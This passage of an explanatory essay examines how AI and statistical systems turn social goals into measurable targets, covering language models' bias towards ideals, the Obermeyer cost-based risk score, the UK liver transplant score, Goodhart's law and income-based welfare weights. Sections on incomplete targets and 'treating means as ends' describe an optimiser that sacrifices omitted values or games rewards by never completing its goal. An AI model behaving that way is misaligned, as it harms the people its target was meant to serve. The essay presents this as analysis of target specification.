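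Sivaprasad and colleagues then tried 500 real quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. In separate conversations, they asked models for the average, the ideal and simply a number. In 444 cases the prompts worked and the average differed from the ideal. The number given in reply to the third request fell on the ideal side of the average in 304 of these cases (68 per cent), compared with the half expected by chance. Most models showed this tendency before any training on human feedback, and such training strengthened it. For the largest Llama 3 model, the share rose from 73 per cent before tuning to 78 per cent after.

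These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the test compares a model's answer with its own idea of the average, not with measured viewing hours. The test also counts how often answers lean towards the ideal but doesn't measure how far. The lean still matters for anyone who uses such answers as forecasts. In a further test, GPT-4 played a doctor and estimated recovery times for 35 sets of symptoms. Its estimate fell on the ideal side of the average 26 times, and the ideal was usually shorter than the average.

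Suppose a hospital admits 100 patients a week and each needs four weeks in bed, so it needs 400 beds. A planner who relies on samples that average three and a half weeks will provide only 350, leaving 50 patients without a bed. The hospital's wish for quick recoveries belongs in its target, where it can guide decisions about treatment, and not in its forecast of how long patients will stay.

Asking for the average instead of an example would have avoided the error in the glubbing test. This is harder in a simulated survey, where a planner sends the model one request for each imaginary respondent. According to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models tuned to follow instructions fail to draw individual answers in the right proportions even when they can state the percentages, and this error carries into every total the planner calculates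 from those answers.

### Simulated citizens

Companies tune most commercial models to produce responses that human raters approve of, but people do not always behave in ways that raters would endorse. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 tuned models with the untuned versions from the same developers. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in games of several rounds, such as haggling over a price or deciding whether to trust a seller who might be lying. The untuned version predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons.

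The result reversed in single-round games, where the tuned version won 57 comparisons to 14. It also did better on choices between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues' explanation is that people's choices are fairly close to the textbook solution in a single round, but that over many rounds people bluff, retaliate and return favours. The bargaining game supports this explanation, since the tuned models won 61 to 32 on the first round and lost 82 to 4 on later ones. A general loss of ability from tuning would not produce that pattern.

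The participants played against language models, mostly without being told, and a count of wins does not show how large the differences were. But if the result carries over to public policy, a tuned model may predict fairly well how claimants first react to a new benefit rule, and poorly how claimants and officials respond to each other over the following year.

Tuned models can exaggerate conduct that people disapprove of. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) asked 871 people how observers would and should respond to everyday breaches of social norms, across 450 scenarios. Doing nothing made up 60 per cent of the responses when the observer was a stranger, against 22 per cent for family and close friends. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, predicted more intervention than people did, especially gossip and verbal confrontation. The human raters expected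 some gossip but thought it wrong.

When the question changed from "would" to "should", the models' answers shifted from gossip to open confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. The models were too harsh on both questions. Rai and colleagues compared the models with people's expectations, often from only three raters per scenario, and did not observe anyone's conduct. Still, a city that relied on such a model might expect neighbours to enforce a noise rule among themselves and so employ too few wardens.

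### From Delphi to longer moral arguments

Work on predicting what people would call wrong is older than work on simulating what they do. In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a system trained on about 1.7 million moral judgements, many of them from crowdworkers. Users typed in an act and got a short verdict such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay". They soon found that adding a phrase about making everyone happy could change the verdict from wrong to acceptable. Critics, including Zeerak Talat and colleagues, objected that Delphi presented the pooled opinions of its annotators as if they were moral verdicts. Jiang and colleagues had called their approach descriptive, but a reply of "it's wrong" reads as a moral judgement rather than a report of people's opinions.

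Models have since become much better at this. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that they now outperform individual people. A council could use such a model as a cheap, rough opinion poll, but would still have to decide how much weight to give the results.

More recent tests assess reasoning as well as verdicts. MoReBench is a collection of 1,000 dilemmas, each with a list of points that professional philosophers thought a good analysis should cover. On a sample of 100 cases, leading models' essays covered around 70 per cent of these points. Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that this understates the models' ability, because the philosophers were writing checklists while the models were writing essays. When Zhu and Lazar asked the models for checklists too, these captured 84 to 89 per cent of the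 philosophers' points and included many relevant points that the philosophers had left out.

This is good evidence that models can find the considerations that bear on a case, but weaker evidence that they can weigh them. The council already knew the considerations and still found it hard to choose between the tenants and the villagers. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a phone, captured 81 per cent of the points in the checklist, nearly matching the leading models, although its essays scored only 54. The checklist therefore mostly measures the ability to list things, and a longer list will catch more points. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting them raised the essay scores by 18 points on average, so the low scores were partly due to flaws in the benchmark.

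### Being justified in an "ought"

A correct verdict can rest on a bad reason. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, imagine someone who could buy a plane ticket or give the money to Doctors Without Borders. Someone who gives because people are dying responds fittingly to the situation, while someone who gives because most doctors have brown eyes does the same thing without understanding why it is worth doing. A system trained to maximise a reward may have no better justification for its action than that it "maximized the reward".

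Language models give reasons for their verdicts, often good ones, but the verdicts may not depend on those reasons. Zhu and Lazar cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which morally irrelevant emotional details shifted models' verdicts by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. People are also open to such influences, so this does not set models apart from human advisers, but it makes a persuasive explanation weak evidence of how a model reached its answer.

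Perhaps the system needs no reasons of its own. Thermometers have none, and people rely on them because someone has checked them against known temperatures. A council can likewise check a forecast of hospital admissions against the admissions that follow. It has no such record for checking the claim that a poor tenant should come before a villager, so it can only compare the model's answer with people's judgements. *The Specification Trap* argues that these judgements cannot settle the matter, because the same recorded judgement could come from a moral conviction, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding or an attempt to influence the system, and collecting more of them does not show which.

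That last claim is too strong, because better data can show much of why people chose as they did. To learn why its officers favoured applicants whose relatives telephoned, the council could hide the calls from some officers, explain the cases better to others, and ask them all to decide again a month later. Comparing their decisions would help a lot to distinguish conviction from pressure, confusion and whim.

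It would not show that the officers were right. Even knowing all the facts, they might sincerely but wrongly believe that persistent families deserve priority. The conclusion still holds, but because of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", not because behaviour is ambiguous. It also applies well beyond machine learning, for instance to economists who infer from past taxes how much a gain to a poor household ought to count.

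Children also learn morality from what other people say and do, so if such evidence can never support an "ought", human moral knowledge is in doubt too. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that learning from examples rules out moral competence, but it does not show that what the learner picks up is true. A child who grew up among slaveholders would have learned that slavery was acceptable. Some of those children came to reject it, through argument, religious conviction or contact with enslaved people. *The Specification Trap* draws on a similar thought when it objects mainly to values that developers fix in advance, and favours systems whose values keep developing through interaction. But revision can also make values worse, so such a system still needs some way to tell an improvement from a decline.

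Language models have an advantage here over systems trained only on choices, because their training text includes the abolitionists' arguments as well as the slaveholders' conduct. Those arguments contain premises about what people ought to do, and a model can validly draw further moral conclusions from those premises. But the mere fact that the abolitionists' premises appear in the text is not a reason to prefer them, since the slaveholders' premises appear there too.

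### What moral claims are about

How serious this problem is depends on what makes a moral claim true, and philosophers disagree about that.

Naturalists hold that moral facts are a kind of natural fact. On one version, goodness is whatever makes human lives flourish, and a naturalist can say that analysing the word "good" won't reveal this, just as analysing the word "water" didn't reveal that water is H₂O. If naturalism is right, data bear directly on moral questions, and a system could in principle discover that a policy is wrong. But records of health, friendship and freedom from fear would be much better evidence of flourishing than records of whom employers hired or what raters preferred. Naturalists also need to defend their account of what goodness is. If one equates it with pleasure and another with the development of human abilities, measuring both more precisely will not show which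 is right.

Non-naturalists, such as Derek Parfit and Russ Shafer-Landau, agree that there are moral facts but deny that they are natural facts. On their view, people come to know basic moral truths by reflection, somewhat as they come to know mathematical ones. Data can show what a policy will do, and perhaps which people tend to judge carefully. A model's predictions of careful people's verdicts would then be a kind of second-hand testimony. Such testimony can justify a belief, just as a student can justifiably believe a theorem because mathematicians accept it, but it is only as reliable as the judges someone has chosen.

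*The Specification Trap* replies to both kinds of realist that, even if moral facts exist, we would not know whether a system had tracked them or a biased sample of human behaviour. This is a real difficulty, but smaller than the one in the original argument, because the paper accepts that if they do exist, learning values is a problem of estimation. Some estimates are better than others, and people often act reasonably on uncertain ones.

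Constructivists hold that moral truths result from a suitable procedure of reasoning and do not exist independently of it. Rawls's reflective equilibrium is one influential method for such reasoning, and philosophers of other schools use it too. People start from their considered judgements, the ones they make calmly and with the facts in view. They look for principles that explain these judgements, then revise whichever of the two seems less secure until they fit together. The council might begin with the principle that visits should go where they prevent most admissions. It then considers a dying man whom a visit would comfort but not keep out of hospital. If the councillors are sure that he should have a visit, they have to change the principle.

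A language model could help here by searching thousands of past decisions for conflicts of this sort and proposing principles that remove them. But coherence alone is not enough, because a prejudiced council could make its prejudices consistent. Defenders of the method answer that a wide search, which includes rival theories and the complaints of people who lose out, makes this harder, but it would still be possible.

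*The Specification Trap* objects that constructivists disagree about the right procedure, and that data on behaviour cannot settle whether Christine Korsgaard's, T. M. Scanlon's or Jürgen Habermas's version is correct. What a model could contribute depends on the version. Scanlon asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject. Because this question is hypothetical, a model that reasoned well about people's likely objections could supply evidence for an answer. Habermas requires that the people affected be able to accept a norm through actual discussion with one another, so even a perfect prediction of the result could not replace the discussion.

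## Turning a social goal into something measurable

Once people have agreed on a goal, someone has to turn it into a number. Goals usually refer to things that nobody records, such as how much care a person needs, so designers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they care about. A badly chosen proxy can prevent them from achieving a goal even when everyone agrees on that goal.

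### A risk score built on spending

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra nursing and easier appointments to patients with complex illnesses. Places are scarce, and many organisations use commercial software to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The software was meant to find the patients who most needed extra care, but it was trained to predict each patient's medical costs over the following year.

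Cost is a tempting proxy for illness because every insurance claim records it, sick people generally cost more, and insurers have their own reasons for wanting to know it. The software predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients, but a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. This was because Black patients had poorer access to care, so they cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. At the score that triggered automatic referral to the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

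Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those above the referral threshold. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a different referral list, replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. In the simulated list, the Black share rose to 46.5 per cent.

They also tested other proxies by training one model to predict cost and another to predict the number of active chronic conditions, using the same records. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group under the first model and 26.7 per cent under the second. They then worked with the developer on a target that combined health and cost. In national data, Black patients had been sicker than White patients with the same score, and the new target reduced that gap by 84 per cent. These changes involved predicting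 a different outcome, without adding a fairness constraint or new inputs.

The number of chronic conditions is still a proxy. A condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so people who rarely see a doctor look healthier than they are.

Press reports identified the product as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth about it in the month the study appeared. The tool remained in use after the criticism. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) included it in *Against Predictive Optimization*, where they limited their case studies to systems still in use. In 2024 the US health department told hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination from such tools by May 2025, but it left the choice of proxy to developers.

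### High risk and high benefit

A hospital could not decide whom to enrol in a programme from a measure of illness alone, even a perfect one, because the sickest patients are not always the ones the programme helps most. If a person's risk of hospital admission is r₀ without the programme and r₁ with it, a risk score estimates r₀, but the benefit of enrolling them is r₀ − r₁.

A weekly visit would lower the risk of admission for both of the council's applicants, from 40 per cent to 39 for Mr Hall and from 20 per cent to 8 for Mrs Reid. A programme with 100 places would therefore prevent one admission a winter if every place went to someone like Mr Hall, and twelve if every place went to someone like Mrs Reid.

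Ranking by risk works when help lowers everyone's risk by about the same fraction. If visits cut each risk by a quarter, Mr Hall's would fall by 10 percentage points and Mrs Reid's by five. Doctors prescribe statins on roughly this basis, because trials found that the drugs cut the risk of a heart attack by a similar proportion in people at high and low risk. But researchers cannot tell from records of risk alone whether a nursing programme also cuts risk by a similar proportion for everyone.

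The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his co-authors have argued that many policy decisions need only a prediction. Their example is deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where a good forecast is enough because carrying one does not affect the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real case in which a decision-maker could safely ignore the effects of the intervention. Even the umbrella decision relies on already knowing that umbrellas keep people dry. Trials have established the effects of statins, but for most social programmes such knowledge is missing. It is hard to get because nobody ever observes the same person's outcome both with and without the programme.

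### The UK liver-transplant score

The British system for sharing out donated livers tries to estimate benefit directly. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three goals the health service considered. Need gives priority to the patients most likely to die without a transplant. Utility favours those likely to live longest after one. Benefit favours those whose lives a transplant would lengthen most.

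Until 2018 a donated liver normally went first to the local transplant centre, which gave it to its sickest suitable patient. Since 20 March 2018 the service has offered about half of deceased donors' livers, those from people who died of brain injury, to named patients across the country. It ranks most adults by a Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant, the body that runs the scheme, defines this as

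estimated five-year survival with this liver − estimated five-year survival on the waiting list

The calculation draws on 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, so a patient's score changes with each liver. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues) describes how the service's statisticians and doctors built the two survival models from registry data, then simulated who would have received livers in cases the models had not been trained on.

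The five-year limit matters most for the young. Suppose that neither Anna nor Brian would live much beyond five years without a transplant. If both receive one and survive the first five years, Anna can expect to live another 30 years and Brian another eight.

| | Alive at five years without a transplant | Alive at five years with one | Score | Expected years after the fifth, with a transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
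| Anna, aged 30 | 45% | 90% | 45 | 27 |
| Brian, aged 62 | 15% | 80% | 65 | 6.4 |

Brian gets the liver because the score leaves out the last column. A young patient like Anna can often survive liver disease for longer, which raises the figure subtracted from her score, and the decades she could gain add nothing. If the service counted whole lifetimes, Anna would come first by a wide margin. That would be a different value judgement, not simply a better measurement, because it would put many older patients at the back of the queue. It would also depend on forecasts for decades ahead.

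PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, accepts that the service lacked longer-term data when it designed the scheme, but asks it to give more weight to years beyond the fifth now that more data exist. The statement also quotes a 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*, which found that some older patients who were not ill enough to qualify for the waiting list had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe disease. A longer time horizon would not necessarily correct this, because the predicted benefit also depends on how the models weight age.

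The patient groups also object that the score leaves out quality of life. One patient waited more than three years and by the second year could do little but nap on the sofa. Patients with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a disease that scars the bile ducts, are often diagnosed in their twenties or thirties and may survive for years in this state. A target based only on survival gives them lower priority because they can survive that long.

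In the scheme's defence, older patients had been more likely to die while waiting. After the change, a larger share of livers went to older patients, death rates on the list became roughly equal across ages, and fewer people died soon after joining it. That shift is a success if the goal is to prevent deaths. The results over a longer period are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports that in the years before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. The figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent since. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly, though this is a weak test of a score designed to increase survival at five years.

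The service updated the score's estimates in October 2022 and also adjusted the score after it had an unintended effect on patients with liver cancer. A formal review later recommended a score based on need that could include quality of life, according to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a September 2025 reply to the draft. The reviewers also recommended that age no longer enter as an unadjusted variable, and that patients have a way to appeal and a tool for calculating scores. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and would move to implementation. NHS Blood and Transplant's public page on the scheme, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, still describes the benefit score as the method in use.

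If the service adopts these recommendations, it will change the goal as well as the proxy. Need has the advantage that doctors can predict it. According to the British Liver Trust, doctors can tell which patients are most likely to die without a transplant, but survival afterwards is hard to forecast, and benefit is the hardest of the three goals to check. This is a reasonable argument for preferring need, but it means that the decision about who should live depends partly on what can be measured.

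A rule that people can read is easier to dispute than a score with 28 inputs, because objectors can point to the line they want changed. Until this month, children in the UK waited behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over. Doctors and families objected that children were waiting five times longer than adults, and on 2 December 2026 the NHS announced that it would give children much higher priority, as The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports.

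### The case against predictive optimisation

The hospital score and the liver score have different faults, and Wang and colleagues argue that such faults are shared by a class of systems they call "predictive optimisation". These systems use machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and make decisions about them based on the predictions. Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight closely because they were widely used and involved serious decisions. The eight predict crime by people awaiting trial, child maltreatment, job performance, dropping out of college, loan default, suicide, medical need and life-insurance risk.

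Developers of these tools generally promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Wang and colleagues raise seven criticisms of those promises.

| Criticism | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student likely to drop out may be moving to another city, so tutoring would not help |
| The target differs from what the developer cares about | Courts want to know about crimes, but the data record arrests |
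| The training data differ from the people judged | A lender has repayment records only for people who got loans |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | COMPAS, a crime-risk tool with 137 inputs, does about as well as a formula with two |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | If two groups reoffend at different rates, a calibrated score gives them different rates of false alarms |
| A proper way to contest decisions uses up the savings | Defendants cannot correct errors in the criminal records that COMPAS uses |
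| People adapt to the measure | Job applicants fill their CVs with words from the advertisement |

A tool can perform much worse than its developer claims. Epic, a large health-software company, reported that its hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a common test of accuracy. The score is the chance that the tool ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who does not, so a coin toss would score 0.5. Hundreds of American hospitals used the tool before a 2021 study measured a score of 0.63, and Epic later stopped selling it in that form.

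Wang and colleagues found some evidence for each of the seven criticisms in all eight cases. They conclude that predictive optimisation should be presumed illegitimate, and that developers should have to justify each system before anyone uses it, instead of leaving critics to prove harm afterwards.

The evidence is partial or circumstantial for more than half of the 56 combinations, including all of those for the life-insurance tool, and is sometimes drawn from a similar product. Wang and colleagues attribute these gaps to secretive developers and a lack of research, which is plausible, but missing evidence cannot show that a system fails. The eight cases were also chosen for their importance, so they cannot show how often such systems fail in general.

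Wang and colleagues also argue that redesign cannot easily remove the seven faults, but the hospital score is a counterexample for at least one of them. A better label cut the racial gap in illness at a given score to about one-sixth of its original size, and the system still predicted outcomes for individuals and ranked them. Some mismatch between target and goal will always remain, as Wang and colleagues point out, but the smaller gap does far less harm. The liver score likewise addresses the first criticism by estimating a difference in survival instead of a risk, though it needs two forecasts and is subject to the errors in both.

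Wang and colleagues allow for repairs such as causal methods and simpler models, but add that each moves a system slightly away from their definition. That makes the general claim hard to refute, because a system repaired enough no longer counts as an example. The claim about who should bear the burden of proof is more useful. Under it, the developer of the hospital score would have had to check whether patients with equal scores were equally ill before selling it, which outsiders eventually did.

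Any verdict also depends on the alternatives, because officials' judgement and fixed rules have faults too. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if nothing better is available. Before 2018, a liver patient's chances depended partly on the region where a donor died. A critic of the benefit score has to show that some other rule would do better than both the score and that earlier system.

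### Goodhart's law

The last criticism in the table is known as Goodhart's law, usually stated as the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when officials use them for control. In an often-repeated example of doubtful accuracy, the colonial government in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed them.

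Wang and colleagues give a more serious example from American kidney transplants. A proposed score would have ranked patients by the years of life they would gain from a transplant. Younger patients gain more years, so a patient whose kidneys failed early would have had a better chance of a new one, and patients would have had less reason to look after the kidneys they had. Concern about this weaker incentive was one reason for rejecting the proposal, though it seems unlikely that many people would damage their own kidneys to improve their chance of a transplant.

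A proxy is easiest to manipulate when people can change it without changing what it is meant to measure. Doctors can change whether a patient is in hospital, for example, but not her age. The statisticians behind the liver score found that being an inpatient was a significant predictor for patients without cancer. NHS Blood and Transplant records that it nevertheless set this factor's weight to zero in May 2023. After that, doctors could no longer raise a patient's score by admitting her, whether or not that was the purpose of the change.

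Measures can also disappoint when nobody games them. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and one of them is ordinary error. Suppose a council's questionnaire measures each applicant's need plus a random error, and that both follow bell curves. The average true need of people who score d points above the mean is then above the mean by

d × (variance of need) ÷ (variance of need + variance of error)

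If need and measurement error have equal variance, people who score 20 points above average are, on average, 10 points above average in need. The questionnaire is still the best guide the council has, but people at the top of the list are there partly because of errors that raised their scores. The higher the council sets the cutoff, the more the selected people's scores overstate their need on average.

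### Targets that leave something out

A target can also fail because it omits something people value, even if every measurement is accurate and nobody cheats. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a theorem about when this happens.

In their model, the world has L attributes that people care about, s₁ to s_L. Welfare, U(s), rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, which the model expresses as C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The designer gives the system a target that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. The system then pushes the target as high as resources allow.

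The first result is that if this process settles, every attribute the target omits ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the target includes. This would increase the score, so the process could not yet have settled.

For any level of welfare u, however low, the system will eventually push welfare below u if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The main theorem shows that this holds for every incomplete target if and only if, for every u, the possible states with welfare of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, this means that any large enough change in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns usually have this effect, because each further gain in one attribute is worth less while the losses elsewhere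 mount.

Suppose a care team has ten hours a day to divide between v hours of visits and c hours of safety checks on medicines and equipment. Suppose also that welfare is ln v + ln c, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra hour of either activity does less good than the one before, and welfare falls without limit as the time spent on either approaches zero. The team's target counts only visits.

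| Hours of visits (the target) | Hours of safety checks | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

The target works at first. As visits rise from two hours to five, welfare rises too, and a council that evaluated the policy then would want to increase visits further. At eight hours the gain is gone. Beyond that, welfare collapses while the target continues to improve slightly.

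Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall in a model of a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, but include only the first two in the target because the others are hard to measure. Total value rises at first, levels off and then drops. It ends lower than it started whichever two attributes the target includes.

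The theorem depends on assumptions that often fail in practice. If the law required two hours of safety checks a day, the team could do no worse than the third row of the table, which is as good as where it started. If volunteers carried out the checks, cutting them would free no time for visits, so the target would give the team no reason to cut them. The theorem also describes what happens when a system pursues its target without limit. But the liver score can only reorder a list, which had 781 people on it in NHS Blood and Transplant's 2024/25 report, and the number of livers is fixed. This limits how much an omitted value such as quality of life can suffer under the score.

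One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe is to hold every omitted attribute at its present level, so that any gain in the target is a real gain. They concede that this is difficult when there are many omitted attributes and some are unknown. The council, for example, can protect safety checks only if someone has thought of them.

The other remedy is to keep changing the target. At each stage, people target the attributes where an extra unit of resources would add the most welfare. In the care example, an extra hour adds 1/v if spent on visits and 1/c if spent on checks. At the start these values are 0.5 and 0.125, so visits are the right target. At five hours each the values are equal, and the council should stop moving hours from checks to visits. Past that point, it should make safety checks the target.

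This guarantees improvement only if the system wastes nothing, so that every loss in an omitted attribute is needed for a gain in the target. A wasteful system might cut most of the safety checks to add one minute of visits, and in that worst case the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. The system must also change the world slowly enough for people to notice and revise the target in time.

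A target that includes the goal itself can still fail. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a target that gives a large reward for reaching the goal and a small one for a step towards it. Suppose an employment agency gives an adviser 100 points when a client finds a job and 5 points for each week a client spends on a training course. If each new client takes 50 weeks to place, placing clients earns an average of 2 points a week, while keeping one client on the course indefinitely earns 5. An adviser who maximises points will therefore never place anyone, although a job earns twenty times as many points as a week of training.

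## Where efficiency and welfare come apart

The targets described so far mostly count one kind of outcome, such as years of survival or hospital admissions. A bypass road or a clean-air rule affects many people in many ways, so adding up its effects requires a common unit, and governments usually choose money. But a pound does more good for some people than for others, so a total in pounds can rise while total welfare falls.

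### Pareto and Kaldor–Hicks

A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Few public decisions meet this standard. A bypass that saves thousands of drivers ten minutes a day does not meet it if one householder ends up worse off. If a government acted only on Pareto improvements, anyone who stood to lose from a decision could block it.

The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed the looser test of allocative efficiency in 1939. Under the Kaldor–Hicks test, the winners must be able to compensate the losers, but they need not do so. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws, its tariffs on imported grain, which made bread cheaper and landlords poorer. The government could have compensated the landlords and still left everyone else better off, so Kaldor thought an economist could recommend repeal. Whether the landlords should get the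 money was, in his view, a political question.

The test requires gains and losses to be measured in money. Economists measure a benefit by willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to have it, and a loss by the least she would accept to put up with it. In an example from Kasy's *The Political Economy of AI* (2024), two apples are worth three euros to you if you would be equally happy with either.

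Many public benefits have no price, so officials have to estimate one. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's manual for assessing spending proposals, describes several ways to do so. Analysts can compare the prices of houses near a park with those farther away, or add up the time and money that visitors spend to reach it. They can also ask people what they would pay, although survey answers are often biased or inconsistent. Officials value time in a similar way. For example, when the Welsh government appraised lower speed limits, it put a monetary value on drivers' lost minutes.

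Willingness to pay also depends on ability to pay, so the villagers in the home-care example could outbid the tenants for visits that would help the tenants more.

### A project that passes the test and lowers welfare

Suppose a project makes a man who earns £100,000 a year £100 richer and a woman who earns £10,000 a year £60 poorer. He could pay her the £60 and keep £40, so the project passes the Kaldor–Hicks test.

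Now suppose that a person's welfare is the natural logarithm of her income. On this common assumption, equal percentage changes in income matter equally, so a rise from £10,000 to £20,000 does as much good as one from £100,000 to £200,000. The two changes in welfare are:

his gain: ln 100,100 − ln 100,000 ≈ 0.001
her loss: ln 10,000 − ln 9,940 ≈ 0.006

He gains 0.1 per cent of his income and she loses 0.6 per cent of hers, so total welfare falls by about 0.005. If he actually paid her £80, each would end up £20 better off, and the project would be a Pareto improvement. So whether the project does good or harm depends on a payment that the Kaldor–Hicks test does not require.

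The result does not depend much on the logarithm. A more general assumption is that an extra pound is worth 1/y^η to someone with income y, where η (eta) sets how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If η is 0, a pound is worth the same to everyone, and if η is 1, welfare is the logarithm of income. In the example, the man's income is ten times the woman's, so a pound is worth 10^η times as much to her as to him. The project lowers total welfare if 10^η is more than 100/60, which is true when η is above about 0.22. Published estimates of η are generally 1 or more.

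### Income-based weights in official appraisal

An analyst can correct for this by multiplying each group's gains and losses by a welfare weight. The formula in the current British manual is

welfare weight of group = (median income of population ÷ median income of group)^1.3

with both incomes adjusted for the size and make-up of households. The exponent is an estimate of η, which the UK government bases on a review of international evidence. If the national median is £30,000, the example comes out as follows.

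| Exponent | Weight at £100,000 | Weight at £10,000 | Net value of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weighting) | 1 | 1 | +£40 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 3.0 | −£150 |
| 1.3 | 0.21 | 4.2 | −£229 |
| 1.4 | 0.19 | 4.7 | −£261 |

Here every positive exponent in the table leads to the same result, but in closer cases the choice of exponent matters. A project that gives the man £1,500 and costs the woman £100 passes with an exponent of 1.0, because her pounds then count ten times as much as his. With 1.3 they count twenty times as much, and it fails. Discounting, which gives future benefits less weight, uses the same exponent because people in future will probably be richer. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* lists estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5, and adopts 1.0. If incomes grow by 2 per cent a year, using 1.3 instead would add 0.6 of a percentage point to the discount rate.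 British guidance therefore assumes that extra money loses its value faster when analysts compare rich and poor people today than when they compare people today with richer people later.

British analysts do not always have to use the weights. If redistribution is an aim of a proposal, or its effects on different groups are very large, they should estimate how it affects each group's welfare. They must show unweighted figures beside any weighted ones. Ministers do not choose projects on the ratio of benefits to costs alone, and a project with a ratio below one can still count as value for money if it has large benefits that nobody can price. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomed the 2026 edition as stronger encouragement to use weights.

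The United States adopted similar weights in November 2023, in a revision of Circular A-4, and dropped them fifteen months later. The circular is the White House Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) guidance to federal agencies on analysing regulations. The revision let agencies weight costs and benefits by income with an exponent of 1.4, but they still had to publish unweighted estimates (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). On 31 January 2025 an executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), told OMB to revoke the revision and restore the 2003 version, which asks agencies to describe who gains and who loses but has no weights. OMB did so in February. A year later, Cordes (2026) still described the 2023 version as rescinded in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

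The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, welcomed the American weights as correcting a "clear empirical flaw" in ordinary analysis, which ignores the fact that an extra dollar matters less to richer people. Viscusi objected in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's …* that the weights moved the government from an efficiency-oriented perspective to a redistributive one.

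The think tank is right that the falling value of extra money is a matter of fact, and Viscusi is right that weighting by it is a choice about whose gains should count. But leaving out the weights is also such a choice. Kasy writes a small change in social welfare as

dF = ω₁dV₁ + ω₂dV₂ + … + ωₙdVₙ

where dV₁ is the change in the first person's welfare and ω₁ is the weight that society gives it. If welfare is the logarithm of income, a small gain of dy pounds changes a person's welfare by dy/y. To get back to a plain sum of pounds, each ω has to equal that person's income y. An analyst who simply adds up the money in the £100 project therefore counts the man's welfare ten times as heavily as the woman's. Kasy calls this way of adding up very anti-egalitarian.

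Weights also bring practical problems. Fraas, Graham and colleagues (2025) raise modelling and data problems with the 2023 guidance in *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*. An agency has to know who finally bears a cost, but a power company that buys a new filter may pass the expense on to shareholders, workers or customers. American regulators also usually put the same money value on preventing a death, whatever the person's income. If an agency mechanically applied the 2023 weights to that value, preventing the death of someone on £10,000 would count 25 times as much as preventing the death of someone on £100,000.

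### Clean air without a money value

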